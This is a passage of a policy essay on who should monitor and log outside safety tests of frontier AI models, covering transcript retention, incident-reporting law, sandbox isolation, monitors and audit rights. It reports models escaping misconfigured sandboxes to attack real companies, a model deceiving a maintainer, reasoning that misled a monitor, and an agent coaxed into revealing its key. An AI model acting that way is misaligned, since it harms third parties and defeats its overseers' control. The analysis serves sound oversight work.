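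Delaying the developer's access to the transcripts would address most of this. The developer could store them unread, perhaps in a sealed log, until the evaluator had settled its findings. Google DeepMind's arrangement already works somewhat like this, as the company receives the evaluators' material after they have done their analysis. SecureBio instead reports overall scores, so that developers can't identify individual tasks and optimise for them.

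Delay has drawbacks, though. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so a developer that had to wait until the end might not know what happened for four weeks or more. That would be far too long if a model attacked a real company on the first day. The agreement would need an exception that lets the evaluator release a run immediately when something goes wrong, and someone would have to notice the problem.

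A developer could still use delayed transcripts to tune its next model, so an evaluator that plans to reuse its tasks also needs a ban on training. Neither the delay nor the training ban requires deleting the transcripts. The danger of early tuning supports a temporary ban on analysis, which Appendix 3.5 allows an evaluator to set.

### Classified and hazardous material

Government evaluators may want to ask about things their governments keep secret, such as details of weapons or unpublished software flaws, and the questions themselves can reveal part of the secret. If the developer stores a question on its commercial servers, staff without security clearance might read it, or a thief might steal it. A promise not to train on the question does not remove the stored copy, and making staff wait before reading it does not protect the secret. A ban on all storage therefore makes sense for classified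 material.

The argument goes further than Appendix 3.5. If a government may not put a secret on an ordinary commercial server, sending it there is a breach even if the server deletes it a second later. Zero data retention on the developer's normal API would therefore be too weak a protection. A test that uses such a secret needs a model running in a facility that the government has approved.

There is little public evidence of how often tests contain classified material, and there would be little even if it were common. Public guidance mostly concerns hazardous information, which may not be classified. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, it also supports withholding sensitive details, such as datasets on weapons and hacking, to avoid misuse and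 contamination. That advice is about what evaluators disclose in general, so it does not establish that keeping a test prompt in a developer's secure log is unacceptable.

The developer can produce the model's answers whenever it likes, but it does not know which questions the expert would choose or which answers are correct. The marking usually stays with the evaluator. SecureBio, for example, does not give developers the solutions to the tasks in its private evaluations. For hazardous but unclassified tests, it may therefore be enough to withhold the marking scheme and restrict who can read the prompts.

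An evaluator can also split a test, running the classified questions in an approved facility and the rest through the API with logging. Because this option exists, a few classified questions don't justify leaving thousands of others unlogged.

### Tests that evaluators might avoid

An evaluator that annoys a developer may find it harder to get access next time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that developers decide who can use their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that knows the developer can read every prompt may therefore hesitate to run tests that could embarrass it, such as checking whether the model favours its maker's products or whether a much-advertised safeguard fails against a simple trick. The missing tests would be hard to detect because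 they would leave no results to publish.

The best evidence comes from an unusually candid passage in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions but writes that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and some of its later judgements. It let companies withdraw silently, and it contested the removals they asked for only when it had a fairly strong reason. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

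METR is also better placed than most to resist pressure. According to its website, it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free model access from them. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. If METR makes allowances, an evaluator that relies on a developer for its income might make larger ones.

However, METR was describing how it ran the exercise and reported the results, and it did not write that it had avoided a test because someone was watching. The pressure came from its relationship with the developer and would have existed without any logs. An evaluator that tests in private and then publishes still has to face the developer's displeasure. Privacy mainly protects exploratory work, in which an evaluator tries many awkward ideas and drops most of them. That is a real benefit, since testers often don't know in advance which ideas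 will prove useful.

Other remedies aim to make evaluators less dependent on developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators working inside a developer, recommends contracts with clear rights of access, so that a company can't easily restrict an evaluator that starts to find something worrying. It also warns that a developer with too much control over evaluators' notes or records could undermine their independence. Some researchers want a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have AI companies pay into a common assessment fund, which would make evaluators less reliant on any one company.

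Until something like that exists, evaluators' fear of being watched is a reason to keep the developer's staff away from exploratory runs altogether. Banning the developer from training on the prompts would not help, because the evaluator worries that someone will read them. Delaying the developer's access would help only a little, since an evaluator may be just as cautious if it knows the developer will read the prompts next month. Zero retention would work, and so might a log that nobody at the developer can open without the evaluator's consent.

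Relying on consent has a weakness, though, because an evaluator that is afraid to run an awkward test is probably also afraid to refuse a developer's request to store the transcripts. It may give the express permission that Appendix 3.5 requires simply because it wants to be invited back. Evaluators could resist more easily if they agreed on retention terms together, so that none had to refuse alone. AEF-1 would be a natural place for such terms.

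## The case for the developer keeping watch

If evaluators agreed among themselves to keep developers out of their tests, developers would have a serious complaint. The model in an outside test is often unreleased, and it may be the version with the fewest safeguards. Appendix 3.4 of the European code, in the text that the Future of Life Institute hosts, asks signatories to give evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the versions with the fewest safety measures, including a helpful-only version if one exists. Ordinary customers don't get these versions. A developer that hands one over and keeps no records could know less about what its most dangerous model did than about how customers use its chatbot.

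The developer is also in the best position to stop the model. An agent needs a response from the developer's servers before each new action, so it can't choose new actions once those responses stop. An evaluator can shut down its own sandbox and harness, as AISI did in July. But if an agent had broken out of the sandbox and copied the harness and the access key for calling the model to a machine elsewhere, the evaluator would have to find that machine, whereas the developer could simply reject the key.

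If a model attacks real systems in one test, the developer can also suspend the unfiltered version for every evaluator until someone understands what went wrong. An evaluator controls only its own tests and may not know who else has the model. But this power helps only if the developer thinks to use it. AISI began testing Claude Mythos 5 without filters the day after Anthropic found the break-ins in July 2026, so Anthropic evidently hadn't suspended AISI's access.

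Cutting off the model doesn't undo what it has already done. A malicious package stays on a public registry until someone removes it, and a program the agent started can keep running.

### What the developer would watch

Some kinds of monitoring reveal much more about a test than others. An automatic check on each request is the most intrusive, because a filter or a second model reads the text as it passes through the developer's servers. It also lets the developer intervene earliest, by holding back a requested action before the harness receives it.

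In a hacking test, a useful check would need to be narrower than one for general misuse. It might look for a command aimed at an address outside the permitted range, or an attempt to upload a package to a public registry. The evaluator would need to supply the list of permitted targets. In AISI's test, a rule about outside addresses would have flagged every download. A rule about publishing code under an invented name would have been more informative, though harder to write.

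A developer can review account activity without reading any inputs or outputs. It looks at which key someone used, for which model, how heavily, when, and from which network addresses. Zero data retention and Appendix 3.5 concern only inputs and outputs, so a developer can probably keep these records without asking permission.

If either kind of monitoring turns up something alarming, the developer can revoke the access key. This is quick, but it stops every run that uses the key. Some hacking runs last more than 30 hours, and a false alarm near the end could waste all of that work. The evaluator can limit the damage by using a separate key for each test, and the developer can suspend a key while it phones the evaluator to ask what is going on.

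### The stolen METR key

The theft of METR's access key in March 2026 shows why a developer might want at least the account-level view. According to METR, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that was reachable from the internet but supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had built the machine's app with AI, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login, leaving the machine open for several days. The thief prompted one of the agents to reveal its key, then installed a separate way back into the machine.

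The thief used roughly $600,000 worth of model access, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR didn't get a bill that could have alerted it, because the developer had granted the credits for free. At the time, there was also no way to set a spending limit on such a key. METR eventually recognised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation, replaced the credentials and alerted the developer.

Every one of the thief's requests went through the developer's servers, so the developer could have seen the usage rise. METR's account mentions no warning from the company, so the theft is an example of what account monitoring could catch, but not evidence that it catches such thefts in practice. The developer would also have had trouble interpreting the figures, since even METR's own staff had taken the usage for normal. Advance notice of large runs and their source addresses would have helped, although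 the thief's requests might still have come from an expected address if they were sent through the researcher's machine.

A spending cap would have limited the loss without anyone watching. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can, and now monitors the keys for unusual use.

The stolen key opened only public models, which anyone can pay to use, and METR believes that the thief took no sensitive information, so the theft doesn't show that a dangerous model escaped an evaluator's control. METR keeps keys for unreleased models and for models without safeguards behind internal barriers. This researcher had no access to those keys, which, if anything, suggests that the barriers worked. The theft also doesn't support reading an evaluator's transcripts, because usage figures alone would have been enough to raise the question.

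A second, more worrying incident came in May 2026, when attackers who appeared to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing credentials. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results that included some output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR has seen no sign that the attackers exploited it. Such attackers would presumably value a key to a model without safeguards much more than a key to a public one. If they stole such a key and the evaluator didn't notice, only the developer could spot its use.

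### Reporting duties and their deadlines

Developers also have a legal argument, because they must report serious incidents and can't report what they don't know about. In the EU, this duty comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk AI systems. Commitment 9 of the code sets out the details for signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from August 2, 2026.

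California's law, SB 53, already applies. Its enacted text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and Counsel Stack's copy of the codified section has the same deadlines. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's equivalent on March 27, 2026, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register. The New York deadlines below come from the State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

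| Rule | Incident | Deadline for the first report | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Commitment 9 | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model | 5 days | Same |
| | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights protections | 15 days | Same |
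| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The company discovers the incident |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers that risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to believe so reasonably |
| | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The company discovers that risk |

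The American laws share a narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers death or injury that results from a loss of control over a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An incident can count without actual harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

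A California emergency services official told a hearing on August 10 that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for this definition, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* for Mission Local. LawAI, which publishes legal analysis of AI policy, found that three of the four categories did not apply and doubted that the fourth did. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to ensure.

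A developer that saw everything in the outside tests would probably also have had no incidents it was obliged to report in California or New York. In AISI's test, for instance, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, but the laws count only deception aimed at the developer. The legal argument is stronger in the EU, where the five-day rule for serious cybersecurity breaches fits such incidents much better. Commitment 9 also covers a model's entire lifecycle, so a breach during a test before release can count.

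### When the clock starts

None of these deadlines is counted from the event. For Anthropic's January incident, which the company found in August, the count would have started only in August. New York's wording is the hardest to evade, because a developer that has learned the relevant facts can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. But the developer still has to learn those facts, and it is doubtful that a company has "learned" what is in a transcript nobody has opened.

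A company that never looks for incidents will therefore never miss a reporting deadline, which undermines the rules' purpose of bringing incidents to light. Other provisions partly offset this problem. Signatories of the EU code commit to tracking serious incidents, and their sources must include media reports, social media posts and research papers. Both American laws require large developers to publish a framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

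None of the three texts settles whether an evaluator's knowledge counts as the developer's. The more natural reading is that it doesn't count until the evaluator tells the developer. Signatories of the code must tell third parties about any direct channels for reporting incidents, which would be pointless if the company were already presumed to know whatever a third party knew. The code also defines an independent evaluator as one free from the company's control, so it is hard to treat that evaluator as the company's agent. The answer could differ for a contractor that a developer pays to run a test on its behalf, because courts often attribute an agent's knowledge to the company it acts for.

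The AISI test shows why it matters whether a tester's knowledge counts as the developer's. AISI's alert came on July 28, and it told OpenAI on August 3. Had the EU's five-day limit applied and AISI's knowledge counted as OpenAI's, a report would have been due by August 2, the day before OpenAI heard about the incident. If only OpenAI's own knowledge counted, it would have had until August 8. The incident may not have been serious enough to trigger the limit, as AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

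A developer could get the knowledge it needs by watching the test, or it could require the evaluator to report any suspected incident within, say, 24 hours. Requiring reports is much less intrusive and would satisfy most of the legal concern, provided the evaluator notices the incident. The evaluator can also report to the authorities itself, since California and New York both accept reports from the public. The reporting laws therefore give a developer good reason to insist on prompt notice, but good reason to watch the test only if it doubts that the evaluator is monitoring it properly.

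### The strain inside the EU code

Signatories of the EU code have a further problem, because the code asks them to prepare records of incidents and also restricts the records they can keep. Recital 10 warns that information about the events behind an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it, and concludes that companies need to document relevant information before anything goes wrong. Under Measure 9.2, they must eventually supply a root cause analysis that describes the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. They must keep their incident documentation for at least five years.

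For an outside test, Appendix 3.5 stops the developer from storing those inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. Combined with Appendix 3.4, this oddly means that the developer gives outsiders the least protected version of its model but, by default, may not record what the model does during the test.

The provisions don't directly contradict each other. Signatories report "to the best of their knowledge", and if they lack some of the required information, they note that in the report. A developer that had deleted the text of a test could therefore file a sparse report and still comply, although recital 10 is meant to prevent sparse reports.

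The evaluator can often fill the gap from its own copy of the transcript, but that copy lacks the model's written reasoning if the developer never released it. Then the developer has the only copy of the reasoning, and deleting it destroys some of the best evidence of why the model acted as it did. This is a strong argument for storage, and it applies most to evaluators with the least access.

In principle, the developer can satisfy both provisions if the evaluator permits storage. They have to agree on this before the first run, because permission given after an incident can't bring back deleted text. But if the transcripts are stored but not read, the developer still depends on the evaluator to learn that something happened. To find out for itself, it also needs permission for some analysis. The two sides could limit the analysis to an automatic check for out-of-bounds targets that alerts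 them both.

An evaluator may also refuse to let the developer store records. Appendix 3.5 contains no exception for emergencies, so a signatory that respects a refusal must go without them. The signatory could make storage a condition of access, but the evaluator's right to refuse would then mean little. Consent therefore works well between parties that already trust each other, but it does not resolve the conflict when the evaluator has the strongest reasons for secrecy. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, could reduce the conflict by clarifying whether a developer may keep a sealed copy for a short time and open it only after a suspected incident.

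### Interference and blind spots

The main objection to watching is that it can give the developer control over the test. A developer with a live view and an off switch could stop a run just before an embarrassing result and call it a safety measure. Even an honest stop changes what the test measures, because if the developer halts a model as soon as it goes out of bounds, the evaluator never learns whether the model would have turned back on its own, as one of Anthropic's models did.

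A live view lets developers choose when to cut off an evaluator, though they could also cut one off without watching. To address this concern, they could agree on rules with the evaluator in advance. The agreement could limit stops to specific grounds, such as contact with a system outside the permitted range, and require the developer to give the reason immediately and allow a rerun in a repaired sandbox. The evaluator could list every stop in its published report. It would also help if the people who can stop a run worked in security and had no part in training the model or publicising it.

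Such rules work only if evaluators will complain when a developer breaks them, and evaluators are used to accommodating developers. METR showed even its post about its own security incidents to several AI companies before publication, and made minor wording changes in response. This isn't sinister, but an evaluator that cooperates this closely with a developer might not object to a questionable stop.

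The other objection is that the developer can't see the sandbox's network traffic from its own servers. This matters a great deal when a real system looks like the intended target, though less when a command names an address that is plainly out of bounds. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the real company that shared its fictional target's web address. If Anthropic's servers had checked the address against a list of permitted targets, it would have been on the list. Someone had to look at the network log or the sandbox's settings to see where the connection went.

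Supporters of developer monitoring can accept this and propose that the evaluator send the developer the outside addresses from its network log as the test runs. The list would reveal little about the test questions, and a program could check it against the permitted destinations in seconds. But the evaluator could run the same program itself and cut the sandbox's connection without waiting to hear from the developer.

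## The case for leaving the watching to the evaluator

If the evaluator can run that check and cut the connection, the developer may not need to watch the test at all. It could set conditions before handing over a model, confirm that the evaluator meets them, and let whoever runs the sandbox watch the test.

The main argument for this division of work is that the evaluator has better evidence. It controls the sandbox, can keep the network log, and knows which machines belong to the exercise. In the test where several models attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, Irregular had given the models the name and the target's internal addresses. A program with a list of those addresses could have flagged the first connection to any other address.

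This arrangement also avoids some of the problems that arise when the developer watches the tests. Nobody at the developer has to read the test questions, and nobody can accuse an evaluator that stops its own run of protecting the model's reputation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, lists independent methods as a benefit of outside assessment, and that independence is easier to defend if the developer doesn't decide when a run ends. The developer can still revoke the access key if an agent escapes the evaluator's control.

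### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic published a detailed version of this arrangement on August 31, 2026, a month after disclosing its first three break-ins. In the meantime, it had paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

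By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The sandbox should connect only to the model's API, with the access keys stored outside the sandbox. This prevents the agent from revealing a key to a thief, as an agent on a METR researcher's machine did in March.

Verification targets the fault behind the July disclosures. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without the isolation controls configured and that the company fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. One attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would probably have exposed the error before the first run.

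Partners should also have the model under test look for ways out of the sandbox. The model first analyses the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise the trial closely and run it offline, ideally inside a second sandbox. A failed escape is limited reassurance, because a stronger model, or the same model with more time, might succeed. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

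Before a run, partners should confirm that the task is solvable in principle, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits on network use. Anthropic wants partners to phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the sandbox leaks, but a claim becomes false, and the model may infer that whatever it has reached is part of the simulation.

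During the run, a monitor should continuously follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor can be another model or a set of fixed rules, but the partner must give it the scope of the exercise. Including the scope partly answers Irregular's complaint that ordinary monitoring tools flag permitted attacks along with forbidden ones. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. The network activity matters because the model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as it did in Anthropic's trial on the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic does not say whether every partner receives the reasoning.

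For its own tests, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before the sandbox carries it out. The practices for partners call only for the monitor to end the run, and by then the harmful command may already have run. An evaluator can hold back suspicious commands itself, because its harness receives every command before the sandbox does.

### Who has to follow them, and who hears the alarm

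The practices apply in full wherever partners run hacking-related tests with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents, but not to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, and it has resumed outside hacking tests with them in place.

It is less clear whether the practices would cover a repeat of AISI's July test, which used Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to that model. They also don't clearly fit the arrangement behind Anthropic's own break-ins, in which Irregular built the environment and Anthropic ran the tests. Anthropic's promise to follow the practices internally should cover such runs, but the published text doesn't specify which company verifies the sandbox when one builds it and the other uses it.

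The practices don't require alerts or logs to reach Anthropic. The monitor has to notify "a human", who could be the evaluator's own engineer. Anthropic sets no deadline for reporting an incident and no period for keeping logs. A partner could stop a run that had attacked a real company, tell nobody outside its own office, and still have followed every published practice, though private contracts may well require more.

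Anthropic gets more involved when a test needs internet access. For unreleased models, it works with the evaluator beforehand to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that go out of scope. This gives Anthropic a say in whether to allow access, but no guarantee that it will be told what happens afterwards.

### AISI's reforms

After its own incident, AISI drew up a similar list. Its staff must now justify internet access, which was previously standard in hacking tests. It is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, so that a model could, for example, download tools from approved sites but not post on GitHub. It is also adding checks that a task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

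AISI is introducing real-time monitoring, which it lacked in July, to flag or block out-of-scope actions during a test. It also wants evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to go beyond what it is allowed to do, and to limit in advance how far it could get. Clear instructions in the prompt help only if the model follows them.

AISI leaves more room for internet access than Anthropic does. Irregular defends this access for some tests, arguing that real attackers use the internet, so an offline test can understate what a model would do in their hands. If the evaluator alone judges that argument, it has an interest in accepting it, because internet access makes its test more realistic and impressive. AISI doesn't say whether anyone outside the institute will review its justifications.

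AISI also does not promise to notify developers within a set time. OpenAI heard about the July incident six days later and responded by announcing a review of its own approach to outside testing. The review was to cover isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a run, and to establish clearer processes for reporting incidents.

### What audit rights would add

A developer that leaves the watching to an evaluator needs a way to check whether the evaluator is doing it. Commercial contracts usually provide this through an audit right, which lets one party inspect the other's work.

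No public testing contract or industry standard appears to give AI developers a full set of such rights. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published concern confidentiality and approval to publish. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) found no shared international standard for outside access as of May 2026 and described access decisions as ad hoc. The report, which the British defence think tank RUSI published with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts.

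The report proposes terms that could serve as a starting point, including a mandatory security assessment of evaluators before they get access, logging and review of their sessions, and a duty to notify the other side of incidents. An evaluator that discovers a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. None of the report's controls is the evaluator's responsibility alone. The developer is responsible for some, and both sides share responsibility for the rest.

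But Hurel and colleagues focused mainly on people who might steal or misuse a model. Their seven categories of risk include model theft, stolen credentials and accidental exposure, but not a model that attacks outsiders during a test. An evaluator with strong passwords and carefully screened staff could score well on such an assessment and still leave its sandbox connected to the internet. An audit right for hacking tests would need to cover the sandbox.

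The developer could start by inspecting the sandbox's settings before a test. Reading the firewall rules helps, but trying to connect to an outside address is better, because people misread rules. The developer would have to repeat the inspection, since environments change. Even the fictional names need rechecking. Irregular searched for real companies with the same name as its target and missed one, and it points out that people register new web addresses all the time. A developer can't attend every run, so it might also want proof of the settings from the hardware.

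The developer could also sample the evaluator's logs. A small sample is unlikely to contain an incident as rare as those in Anthropic's transcripts, so its main use is to check that the logs exist and that the monitor works. The developer should choose the sample. Since it knows when its servers handled the evaluator's requests, it can ask for the network log from a particular hour and see whether the evaluator has one.

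To test the monitor, the two sides could stage violations, such as a harmless connection to a forbidden address, and see whether anyone responds. If the monitor missed one violation in five, ten such drills would have about an 89% chance of revealing at least one miss. The developer would learn more from this than from reading a few dozen uneventful logs, provided the drills resemble what a model might do.

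A notification deadline would work best if it ran from the first alert, since an evaluator can take days to decide what an alert means. If that deadline had been 24 hours, AISI would have told OpenAI by July 29, five days earlier than it did. The first notice could be short, as long as the evaluator identified the model and said whether the run had stopped.

Most of this is compatible with the European code of practice, because Appendix 3.5 does not cover firewall rules or network logs. An evaluator might still worry that an audit is a pretext for studying its tests or putting pressure on it. The contract could allow only the developer's security staff to carry out the audit, or let both sides choose an outside firm. A government institute whose machines also handle classified work may insist on an outside firm with security clearance.

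### Whether evaluators can do the job

All of this takes time, and evaluators have little to spare. Some told Axios that they now get days to study a model before release, down from weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Anthropic would like partners to test their sandboxes "at length" before they start, which would leave them even less time to study the model.

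Evaluators can also lack security expertise. In May, after a tip that attackers were targeting it, METR took nearly all its public services offline. A few days later it restored one without noticing the flaw in it that exposed METR's database. METR has since hired a security lead, expanded its logging and worked to remove the "noise" alerts that can hide a real one. An evaluator with fewer staff or less money would find these improvements harder to make.

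However, the protections that take the least work are also among the most effective. Once an evaluator has set up a firewall to block outside connections and a program to end any run that attempts one, nobody has to watch the runs overnight. Tests with internet access are harder to protect. For these, a developer could lend evaluators a monitor like the classifier Anthropic built for itself, which they could run on their own machines and adapt to each test. The developer could also give them more time.

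A developer could instead refuse to work with any evaluator that can't monitor its own tests. That seems reasonable for a hacking test with the filters off. If developers applied this rule to every test, they might end up with only a few large evaluators, and each would be harder to replace if it made a mistake.

Evaluators also have a reason to play down their mistakes, because developers are their customers or control their access to models. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on August 7 a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was ongoing and declined to give details. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue,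 seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue and that it had told the affected developers in late July. So Irregular almost certainly knew about Google's case when it declined to answer.

There is an innocent explanation for the timing of Irregular's account. The company says it waited for its customers to make their announcements first, and a supplier that names a client before the client is ready may be breaking a contract. Developers mainly care whether the evaluator tells them, and Irregular says it did so within days of hearing from Anthropic.

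Irregular's later account illustrates the problem better. It admits to human error and accepts that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most such incidents. But it argues that the attacks on the company with the matching name reveal nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour. Anthropic reran parts of its transcripts and found otherwise. If Irregular had held the only records and written the only account, developers might have fixed the sandbox and learned nothing about the models.

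Developers are also tempted to minimise their failures. Google's confirmation came about seven weeks after Irregular says it told the developers, while AISI and METR both published unflattering accounts of their own failures. Moving the watching to the developer would therefore change who risks embarrassment without removing the incentive to minimise it. A contract could help by protecting evaluators from losing future work when they promptly report their own mistakes. Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture", which means looking for causes before assigning blame, when it took responsibility for the fixes in July, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. Anthropic could treat its partners the same way.

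The four companies' cases also show how far one supplier's error can spread. Constantin argues that because the cases stem from one misconfigured environment, rather than from four laboratories separately losing control of their models, the problem is supplier management and not what the models can do. That largely explains how the models got online, but not why they attacked.

Sharing a supplier both weakens and strengthens the case for leaving the watching to the evaluator. A mistake at Irregular exposed four developers at once, so many tests depended on the same people noticing it. But Irregular could find the problem across all four developers' runs and fix it once, while each developer could see only its own model's runs. An inspection by any one of the four might have protected the other three, but each client may assume that another has already inspected the environment. The clients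 would therefore do better to commission one inspection together and share the result. Their contracts should also require the supplier to warn every client when it finds a fault, without naming the client whose test revealed it.

Outside review can address both the conflict of interest and the shared blind spot. A reviewer can compare the evaluator's logs with the developer's transcripts without showing either side the other's confidential information. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and AISI intends to have METR review AISI's own incidents. METR had a security consultancy, Calif, validate its findings on the stolen key and carry out a separate assessment.

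The pool of reviewers is small, though, and its members know each other well. METR uses sandboxing tools that AISI helped it adopt, so it may share some of AISI's assumptions about what those tools can contain. It also depends on Anthropic for access to models, and it is responsible for tests of its own. METR reported in August that an initial scan of those tests found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. But Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts missed an incident, and METR's scan would benefit from the same outside scrutiny.

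## Testing on the developer's own systems

An evaluator can also work on the developer's own computers, usually in its offices. If the sandbox and harness run there too, the developer has the network log and the sandbox settings as well as the transcript. It could then in principle see everything that happens in the test, if someone there checked these records.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two early trials of this arrangement. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the infrastructure data. They also had so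 much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators similar access.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

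Some information is off limits, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture is that evaluators also work with other companies and might accidentally disclose details, and that those details rarely matter for assessing risk. If they do matter, Anthropic can share them after explicit internal approval.

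Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in predefined categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and it has the final say on what falls into a category. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified and how much access it actually received.

These are the terms for the highest of three tiers, which only METR has reached. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what the evaluator sees and has to approve anything the evaluator publishes.

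The account by 春夏冬 mentions neither a right for Anthropic to monitor the evaluators' own work nor a promise not to. Companies commonly log activity on the computers they issue, so Anthropic probably does some monitoring unless the contract rules it out. Those logs could show Anthropic much more of the investigation than a transcript of the test would, including which files the evaluators opened, whom they messaged and which criticisms they drafted and then dropped.

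*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists supervising evaluators and limiting what they can take offsite among the ways to protect a developer's secrets. These precautions are sensible, but together they could leave evaluators recording their doubts about a company on a machine the company can read. The contract could restrict the machine's logs to security staff who suspect a leak, and require Anthropic to tell METR whenever someone opens them.

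### What Anthropic redacted

Since the announcement, METR has published work done under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, examined Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, without the new access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

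春夏冬 reports that METR, in its review, agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR also doubted that the company's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic's internal report included examples of worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, that were left out of the public version. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested.

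Anthropic therefore allowed criticism that it could have blocked. But even an unused veto can affect a report, because an evaluator may soften the draft before the company sees it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline requests, but METR got more than it had expected.

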